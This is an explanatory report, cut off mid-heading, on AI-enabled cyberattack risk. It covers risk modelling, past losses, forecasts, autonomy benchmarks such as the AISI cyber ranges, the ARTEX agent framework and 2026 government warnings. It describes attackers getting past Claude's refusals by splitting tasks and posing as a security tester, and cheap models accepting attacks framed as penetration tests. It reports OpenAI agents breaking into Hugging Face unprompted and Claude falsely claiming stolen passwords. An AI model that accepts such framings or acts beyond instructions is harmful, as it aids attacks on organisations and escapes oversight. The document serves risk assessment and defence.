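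On the one attack that both Claude and human experts assessed, the experts expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The other eight results, which used Claude instead of people, may therefore be too low. But other assumptions push the estimates up, because the models give attackers unrestricted access to the AI and have defenders do nothing new in response. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

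The estimates are also dated. The best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. One participant in a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the SaferAI work, doubted that test scores revealed much about the likely impact of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release. One of the modellers agreed that relying on two tests was probably the main limitation.

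Records of real misuse could replace some of the guesswork. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), of Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts and mapped how the attackers used AI onto the same MITRE catalogue. Their data cover only Anthropic's own models and only the attackers it caught, but they can show at which stages attackers use AI.

Nuclear engineers also had to work with weak risk estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* notes that critics disputed the probabilities in WASH-1400, an early American study of reactor accidents. The study nevertheless identified seemingly minor faults as the main source of danger, and four years later such faults caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Regulators eventually set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year on the probability of core damage. This precedent favours building risk models even when the inputs are poor, but the comparison is imperfect because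 people who misuse AI, unlike faulty reactor parts, can study the safeguards and look for ways around them.

### Rare catastrophes and many attempts

An expected yearly loss can obscure a small chance of enormous harm. Murray and colleagues admit that their method handles such extremes badly, and suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

Suppose, for illustration, that each serious attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 2% for 200 attempts and 18% for 2,000. In this example, AI that led to ten times as many serious attempts would greatly increase the risk, even if it made nobody more skilled.

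Real attempts are not independent, and the actors are not equally able. The result for 2,000 attempts changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption about the 2,000 attempts | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance | 18% |
| Attackers learn, and the chance per attempt doubles after the first 1,000 | 26% |
| Defenders learn, and the chance per attempt halves after the first 1,000 | 14% |
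| Success requires a shared flaw that exists in 1 year out of 100 and gives each attempt a 1 in 100 chance | 1% |
| The ablest actors, who make 100 of the attempts and carry 80% of the danger, stay out | 4% |

With the shared flaw, the average chance of success per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of any catastrophe in a given year drops to 1%, because no attempt can succeed in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year, about 20 attempts succeed. The long-run number of catastrophes is the same as in the independent case, but they come in clusters, which repair crews and emergency funds are least able to handle.

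Deterrence greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe in this example even though it removes only 100 attempts, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to that risk. States have reasons to hold back. In the infrastructure scenarios that Murray and colleagues model, the attacker wants to cause disruption without provoking full-scale retaliation. AI could undo the benefit of deterrence even if governments remained deterred. If it gave the other 1,900 attempts a quarter of the most capable actors' success rate, the chance of catastrophe would be about 53% without any attempts by the most capable actors.

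All these results depend on a starting probability that nobody has measured. If attempts are independent, dividing that probability by ten lowers the result from 18% to 2%, and multiplying it by ten raises the result to 86%.

### The historical record

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent with a background in reinsurance, starts from what past events have cost. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 "cyber catastrophes" between 1998 and 2024, each of which hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, while natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. Events from 2004 or earlier account for 82% of the cyber losses. The average event cost $14.8 billion, more than any event since 2009, including NotPetya at $13 billion.

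Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, argues that cyberattacks do less harm because their damage is easier to reverse. He compares a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, which cut off power to 230,000 people for up to six hours, with Hurricane Ida, which left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. The hurricane outage lasted so long because crews had to replace over 22,000 destroyed poles one by one, whereas engineers can often undo a cyberattack from a keyboard. Cyberattacks have caused far fewer deaths and much lower costs than people warned, and Johansmeyer endorses the spirit of the analyst James Lewis's argument that they have never produced the mass casualties and destruction that the word "catastrophe" implies.

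Johansmeyer did not change his mind after four more events in 2023 and 2024. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he estimates their combined cost at $5.7 billion and concludes that such events are becoming more frequent but smaller. One of the four, the CrowdStrike outage, was caused by a software error, not an attack.

Johansmeyer acknowledges that the data are weak. Many estimates come from popular articles that give no method. Published figures for NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion, and he describes his figure for one 1998 virus as close to guesswork. Several of the largest losses rest on estimates by Mi2g, a firm that critics accused of spreading alarm. If Mi2g exaggerated, the true losses were even smaller, which would strengthen his argument.

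One reply is that the record comes from a world without capable AI agents. The list ends in 2024, and all but a few of its events predate widely available language models. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, *A Mythos moment?*, that frontier AI increases the speed, scale and complexity of attacks. It also strengthens defence, but they think the costs may favour attackers. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that AI could uncover years of accumulated flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

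Another reply is that the losses on Johansmeyer's own list are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for most of the total, so the next one can dwarf everything before it. The costliest event through the end of 2002 caused about $40 billion in losses. Within the next two years, the SoBig and MyDoom worms cost about $73 billion each, together making up 41% of all losses on the list. A quiet period is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar attack were 10%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 27 years.

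Reversibility is the strongest part of Johansmeyer's case, because it does not depend on the quality of the loss data. An AI that doubles the number of attackers does not make deleted files any harder to restore from a backup. The argument is weaker where an attack destroys physical equipment, or where agents break in again faster than engineers can rebuild. In *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer attributes only $40 billion in losses over 26 years to states, roughly a ninth of the total, but the record cannot show whether states were unable to do more damage or chose not to. Dollar losses also cannot show whether an attack could kill more than 50 people, which is the test in California's definition.

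### Experts, forecasters and insurers

Where data is lacking, analysts have to rely on judgment. Expert elicitation of the kind SaferAI uses is most useful for finding where experts disagree. If two specialists reach different totals, analysts can use the model to see whether they differ about the number of gangs or about one stage of the attack. The model cannot show that either specialist is right, and SaferAI's sample of nine volunteers is small.

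Forecasting panels estimate the likelihood of harm directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate of the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the event, if it occurs, will come by 2035. The question covers accidents as well as misuse, so these figures are not estimates for deliberate attacks alone.

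The experts gave much lower odds to an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. They also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The cybercrime forecast is more useful for judging the panel because anyone can check it within a few years.

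Forecasts about unprecedented disasters are very hard to check. On the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community put the chance at 1%, and it did not happen. But that outcome would have been about as likely if the true chance had been 0.1% or 10%.

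Expertise does not guarantee more accurate forecasts either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters underestimated that year's gains on Cybench, one of the two tests behind SaferAI's estimates. Some had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

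Insurers start by assuming that a disaster has happened, then estimate the losses. In a 2015 scenario for Lloyd's of London, a cyberattack causes a blackout in the north-eastern United States and losses of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. IBTimes UK's *The $120bn threat* describes a 2017 Lloyd's scenario of an attack on a cloud provider, with an average loss of $53 billion and a range of $15 billion to $121 billion. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that an attack on the global financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer does not find this figure credible, since it is about ten times the combined cost of every cyber catastrophe on his list.

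These scenarios help an insurer check whether it could pay, but a large estimated loss is not evidence that the event is likely. The scenarios are also hard to compare. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks* notes that they differ in method and in what they count, and proposes a common model that separates direct losses from the ripple effects on other industries. It is also unclear who would pay. Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, describes a grid by the analytics firm CyberCube that sets six families of AI event against eleven types of insurance policy. CyberCube left every square blank because each insurer has to work out for itself what its policies cover.

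Falling cyber insurance prices are weak support for Johansmeyer, because prices mostly reflect competition and the ordinary claims that insurers expect to pay. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found prices still falling in October, despite warnings from the head of JPMorgan. The insurer Coalition does expect AI to raise claims and premiums, mainly through more frequent email and payment fraud, according to Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*. Prices may also leave out extreme losses. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports the reinsurer's view that private companies cannot carry extreme cyber losses that hit many clients at once.

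Governments would then bear much of the cost, and some have begun to prepare. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers approved exercises on AI cyberattacks against banks. Sellers, in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026), compares the scenarios to those insurers have modelled for years. The exercises cannot produce a probability, but they can test how quickly banks and regulators would recover, which the harm formula does not separate from its figure for damage.

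## What AI adds to a cyberattacker

Uplift is how much AI helps a person carry out a cyberattack. Autonomy is how much of the attack AI carries out without human direction between steps. In the harm formula, uplift mostly adds new actors and improves their chances of success, while autonomy mostly increases the number of attempts.

Researchers need human participants to measure uplift. Suppose they ask 40 novices to break into the same practice network, and give half of them a model and the other half only a search engine. If eight of the 20 with the model get in and two of the 20 without it do, the uplift is 30 percentage points. The same trial with professionals might show almost no uplift, since most of them would get in without the model. An uplift figure therefore applies only to the kind of user tested and the tools the model was compared with.

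Researchers measure autonomy by giving a model tools and a goal and recording how far it gets alone. They don't have to recruit participants and can repeat the test overnight, which helps explain why most published cyber results are of this kind. A model that can take over a network alone will clearly help even a novice. But these results are an imperfect guide to uplift, because a model that fails alone may still be very useful to an expert who can get it past the step where it fails.

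### Isolated challenges and exploit tests

The simplest autonomy test is the capture-the-flag challenge. A tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of these challenges at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert tasks. That figure is an average over five runs, each with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

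These challenges leave out most of an attack. The tester guarantees that a usable weakness exists, a guarantee real attackers don't have. The model does not have to choose a victim or move from one machine to another, and nobody is trying to stop it.

Exploit tests use flaws from real software. ExploitBench gives a model a description of one of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model then tries to write a working exploit for that flaw with the usual protections switched on. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from a wider range of software, but its standard setting switches those protections off. Its makers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way, so a score of 65% may be close to the highest possible.

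Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. But the intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain.

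Epoch AI found two reasons why some commentators had wrongly concluded that the two models were equally good at hacking. Some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and many of the older tests were too easy to separate the models. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench, one of the two tests that SaferAI had based its risk estimates on the year before.

Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. It tests whether a model can read reports about attackers and write rules for detecting them. The index can show that AI has become better at attacking, but it gives little evidence of whether defenders have gained as much.

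### Finding flaws in real software

A model's ability to find unknown flaws is harder to test than its ability to exploit known ones, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws that exist. Researchers can count the flaws a model finds in a browser but not the ones it misses. They also cannot tell from the count alone whether the model was better than its predecessors or its users searched for longer.

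*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Anthropic's claim that its model Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Epoch AI then counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded for 21 notable organisations. The number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May.

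Much of that rise may come from spending. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in credits, so they searched their code much harder than before. To isolate the effect of the model, someone would have to run old and new models over the same code with the same budget. A startup called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

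The sceptics have better evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Earlier models may already have been good at this work, or curl may have had too few flaws left for the test to show a difference.

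Companies with more ordinary code were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. This is a risk for defenders who sort flaws by severity and leave the minor ones for later.

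Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them is probably that it raises fewer false alarms. A model that can write a working exploit can use it to check that a suspected flaw is real. This helps attackers as much as defenders, since both waste less time on dead ends.

### Attacks on a simulated network

A cyber range simulates something closer to a whole attack. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts in its first evaluation. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

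Mythos Preview failed at AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes operational technology. It got stuck among the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could interfere with industrial equipment. In May 2026 AISI published results for a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

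Shah presented this as a model gaining new abilities within a month. But Epoch AI says the stronger version was the one Anthropic had already given its partners on 7 April, so the May results mainly corrected an underestimate.

CyScenarioBench, another set of simulated attacks, comes from the security firm Irregular and counts only runs that a model completes from start to finish. Anthropic used it to test Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview launched in June. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its report on tests of the new model, that Mythos 5 was only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cyber tasks.

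| Model | "The Last Ones", full runs | "Cooling Tower", full runs | CyScenarioBench, full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version released in April | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | – | 16.6% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | – | – | 0% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 0% |

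Ten attempts are a small sample, so a model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. On a long task, small improvements at each step also have a large effect on the overall success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the chance of passing each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the chance of finishing the whole attack from 30% to 60%.

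An attacker can also get better results by paying for more tokens. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The published success rates are therefore a minimum for an attacker who pays for more.

In other respects the ranges are too easy. AISI placed the models inside the network and told them to attack it, so they never had to get in from outside. The simulated companies had no staff watching for intruders and lacked much of the security software that real ones use. AISI also did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

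The results could be very different on a defended network. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team, and any alert ended the attack, only 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps without an alert. A model that finishes 6 in 10 attempts on an undefended network would then finish about 1 in 10. But an alert ends an attack only if someone acts on it in time. A team that takes four hours to respond would not stop an attack that takes three. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its future ranges.

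### What has overtaken the International AI Safety Report

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, two months before Mythos Preview, Bengio and colleagues found that AI could support many stages of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one alone. The commentator foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition treated AI cyber risk largely as a hypothesis, while the 2026 edition cited real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by states.

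The finding about long attacks was soon out of date, because by May a model had completed both of AISI's ranges. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

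In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, without anyone telling them to. In September, OpenAI classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under the company's framework, a model reaches that level if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI was judging its own model, but it had good reason not to apply the label lightly, because the label triggers the strictest safeguards. The classification also concerns well-defended targets, which AISI's spring tests could not cover.

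The word "reliably" in the February finding may still be accurate, but attackers do not always need reliability. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Repeated attempts against one bank are not independent, because the first failure may alert its staff. A ransomware gang can avoid that problem by attacking each of a thousand companies once. An intelligence service that wants access to one particular ministry cannot, so an unreliable model is much more useful to the gang.

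### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, mainly to approve moving to the next stage. The attackers got round Claude's refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients.

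The attackers had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for anyone to verify its account.

The 80–90% figure describes Claude's share of the work, but a person who makes only a few decisions in an operation may still determine whom it harms. The campaign mainly demonstrates that AI can let each operator supervise several intrusions at once, though these intrusions relied largely on common tools and well-known methods. Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic could see what was happening and close the accounts.

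### ARTEX

The campaigns of 2026 are harder to monitor. In July a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents carries out the steps with little further direction. ARTEX is scaffolding without a model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi.

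Criminals and spies were using ARTEX by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice of 13 November. Their targets worldwide included banks, governments, hospitals, and energy and telecoms companies. In some cases, the attackers obtained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, they broke into financial institutions and stole personal information about some 67,000 people.

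In one of the FBI's examples, the attackers also compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. According to the FBI's notice, this gave them access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. But the version of the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried on 19 November says it led only to "attempted sign-ins" at those accounts, so it is safer to treat the number as a count of targets than of victims.

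The attackers rarely needed the best models. Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems that investigators examined, and DeepSeek's cheap Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes their popularity to a balance of ability and low cost, and to the lack of visible refusals when the user describes an attack as a penetration test. Restricting access to Mythos would not have hindered these attackers, and no company can stop those who run downloaded models on their own machines by closing their accounts.

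Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop its spread. Its developer took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but people had already copied it more than 12,000 times. According to figures in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, a search of internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count shows how widely the tool has spread rather than how many people misuse it.

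The best-documented user is an experienced China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. In October Microsoft reported that the group had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) treats the existence of a reusable tool that others could pick up as more important than the group's identity. The attackers used existing techniques, but their ability to link them together and repeat them automatically across many targets was new.

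The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations. This is plausible, since the user only has to state a goal. But the FBI does not compare what these people achieve with ARTEX to what they achieved with older automated hacking tools, so it is unclear how much ARTEX adds. The evidence for speed and scale is better, because investigators can read times and numbers of targets from the attackers' own systems.

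### The warnings of November and December 2026

Several governments issued warnings within a few weeks of one another. On 21 November, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) reported that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for months. The Centre added that targeted organisations were not necessarily compromised. Of the AI attack infrastructure it could identify worldwide, about 46% was associated with ARTEX, 28% with CyberStrikeAI and 14% with PentAGI. Attackers would therefore still have other tools if ARTEX were removed completely.

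On 24 November, Italy's national cybersecurity agency warned of agentic AI that could compromise many systems in a few hours (Italpress, *L'ACN lancia l'allarme*, 2026). A day later, Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reported traces of AI agents in attacks on Italian targets. The cybersecurity agency's director, Andrea Quacivi, urged chief executives to replace or repair outdated technology immediately because its vulnerabilities could now prove fatal.

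The most precise account came from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, which is separate from the British agency of the same name. In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, it announced its first confirmed cases of such attacks. The agents searched for weaknesses, chose tools, assessed the results and planned their next steps. When a defence blocked them, they could switch to another known method. The agency also found that the number of such agents accessible online had almost doubled since October.

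The Swiss advisory of 24 November counted every known attack as a success. Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that attackers had got into systems in four of five confirmed cases (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents 'cannot get into a system' without a flaw*). Three of the five attacks had targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that in Switzerland includes electricity, drinking water and telecoms suppliers, and two of those three succeeded. There were no major outages. The agency did not name the victims and did not know who the attackers were.

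Four out of five can't be taken as the success rate of AI agents, because the Swiss agency learns of an attack only if the victim notices it and someone reports it, and a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The same agents may have failed against thousands of other Swiss systems. The Swiss cases show that agents have got into the computers of infrastructure operators, but not that the attackers reached the equipment that delivers water or power.

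On 30 November Canada disclosed unauthorised activity in its government's networks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) attributed it to attackers who appeared to be using AI, and warned that the government might take some public websites offline while installing patches. Slashdot's *Canada Joins UK, European Commission In Reporting AI-Assisted Cyberattack* (2026) noted that Britain and the European Commission had already made similar disclosures. The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) cited Reuters on a worldwide surge in AI-driven hacking.

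On 5 December the FBI widened its warning with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks", with government and law enforcement among the targets since at least October. The bureau uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI, including cheap language models as well as the best ones. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, so its notice is better evidence that such attacks are happening than of how common they are. ThreatRoundup reports that CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, had issued guidance earlier that week and said it had responded to incidents at infrastructure operators and at all levels of government.

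Investigators usually have to infer that an attacker used AI. The FBI looks for decisions made faster than a person could make them, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. Some traffic from the tool ARTEX also contains its name. But ordinary automated programs can be just as fast, and an attacker can remove or fake the name. This may be why the Canadian government wrote only that the activity "appears" to involve AI.

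AI is also easy to blame for unrelated failures. A run of disruptions began in the United States in mid-November, around the time of the FBI's first notice. They included a Microsoft 365 outage, an hours-long nationwide halt to flights and problems at major banks. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX, and that technical faults explained several of them.

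### How far the sceptics are right

Orange Cyberdefense, a European security company that tracks extortion by hackers, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that it had found no fully AI-run hack among its cases. The Canadian agency also considers cyberattacks "not yet fully autonomous", because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation.

Orange Cyberdefense's finding is strong evidence that AI is not running criminal operations without people, but much weaker evidence that AI has changed little. A gang that delegated nine-tenths of its work to AI agents would not count as fully AI-run, even if it attacked ten times as many companies as before. Extortion cases also exclude espionage, since spies do not demand payment from their victims, and the two best-documented campaigns were espionage. Victims who see only the results of an attack often cannot tell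 how much of it a person carried out.

The agents' methods give the sceptics a better argument. According to the Swiss agency, the agents get in through weaknesses such as weak or factory-set passwords and vulnerabilities that are already public. Schütz's remark that an agent cannot get into a system that has no flaw applies equally to people, and it means that well-known precautions still work. The Canadian agency considered much of the activity widespread and noisy enough for sophisticated defenders to detect. In at least one case that the FBI recorded, security software of the kind that AISI's ranges lacked blocked ARTEX's attempts to spread to a network's central servers.

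Attackers' use of old methods is less reassuring where defenders are slow. The Swiss agency now wants organisations to install critical patches on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, but many hospitals and small firms take weeks. Some of them escaped attack for years because no skilled criminal had time to target them. An AI agent that searches every system removes that protection. The FBI has found ARTEX especially good at breaking into neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. The Canadian agency also expects AI-enabled attacks to become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improves.

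Faster attacks are also harder to defend against. The FBI advises organisations to let software automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, and to have staff review those decisions afterwards. A bank can probably tolerate a few mistaken lockouts, but a hospital or power company has to weigh the harm an intruder could do against the harm of disconnecting its own equipment over a false alarm.

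## Attacks on power, water and other physical systems

AI agents broke into the computers of two Swiss infrastructure operators in November 2026, and nobody died. A deadly attack also has to stop or damage equipment that people depend on, and keep it out of action long enough to matter. The argument that AI makes such an attack likelier has four premises:

1. AI can get attackers into the networks of infrastructure operators.
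2. AI can supply the specialised engineering knowledge that such attacks used to require.
3. Attackers can make the effect wide and lasting.
4. Someone who is able to do this wants to.

AI mainly affects access and knowledge. How long an attack's effects last depends mostly on the equipment and the people who repair it, and motive depends mostly on politics. If an attack would have no lasting effect, or no one has a motive to carry it out, better hacking tools add little to the risk of mass deaths, because the harm formula multiplies these terms together.

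### From an office computer to a turbine

A utility usually runs at least two networks. The office network carries email, billing and maintenance records. The control network connects sensors, operators' screens and programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small, rugged computers that switch pumps, valves and circuit breakers. A careful utility puts barriers between them, so an intruder with a manager's stolen password can read the maintenance schedule but can't send commands to a turbine.

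An intruder who gets past the barriers still has to understand the plant. A controller may hold hundreds of unlabelled numbers, and changing the wrong one might do nothing or set off an alarm. The same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on pressure, temperature and what the other machines are doing.

Separate safety controllers further limit the damage by shutting a process down when a reading passes a set threshold. Many plants also have mechanical protection that software cannot override, such as valves that open by themselves under high pressure. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but an error in the attackers' code apparently made the controllers shut the plant down.

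Staff can often run equipment by hand if enough of them know how and can reach the site. Neighbouring utilities also tend to have controllers of different makes and ages, so attackers may have to rebuild an attack for each plant.

These protections do not help if a company stops its own service. In May 2021 ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. Attackers can therefore interrupt a physical service without understanding how it works, although a precautionary shutdown leaves the equipment intact.

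### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian grid

Three attacks from before capable AI show how much work it used to take to disrupt physical systems. Stuxnet was malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. According to Wilson's Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* (2026), the attackers spent years preparing and built a physical replica of the centrifuge systems to test the malware on. Neither government has acknowledged the operation, so there is no official figure for its cost. Russian military hackers carried out the other two attacks, on Ukraine's electricity grid.

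| Attack | Preparation | Effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Years, with a replica of the target | About 1,000 centrifuges wrecked, by outside estimates | Months |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least six months inside the networks | 230,000 people without power | Up to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Months, with purpose-built malware | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity lost | About an hour |

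In 2015 Ukrainian engineers restored power by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. The 2016 attackers seem to have wanted a longer outage. Dragos, an American industrial-security firm, concluded in 2019 that they had also tried to disable protective devices so that equipment might be damaged when engineers restored power, but that part of the attack failed.

State teams with months of access caused power outages that lasted a few hours, with no reported deaths. If AI cut the preparation from a year to a month, the same team could attack twelve times a year instead of once. But twelve six-hour outages would probably kill far fewer people than one that lasted two weeks.

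### Access to operators' networks

Besides the Swiss break-ins, the best-documented case is a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An unidentified attacker broke into its office network in January 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Dragos found the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for reconnaissance, writing tools and moving through the network. Claude also identified a gateway to the industrial systems as a valuable target. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that the attacker then tried and failed to guess the gateway's passwords, and that Dragos found no evidence of access to the industrial systems.

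The Monterrey case supports the premise as far as the office network. An ordinary defence stopped the AI-assisted attacker at the boundary in that one attempt.

The main objection to the premise is that attackers often don't need AI to break into these systems. Some operators connect their controllers directly to the internet, where anyone can find them with a public scanning service. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* explains that the intruders in the July 2026 attacks on U.S. water utilities bypassed the office computers and went straight for the controllers. AI may help attackers find and try such devices faster, but disconnecting the controllers from the internet would stop both human attackers and AI agents.

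### Engineering knowledge

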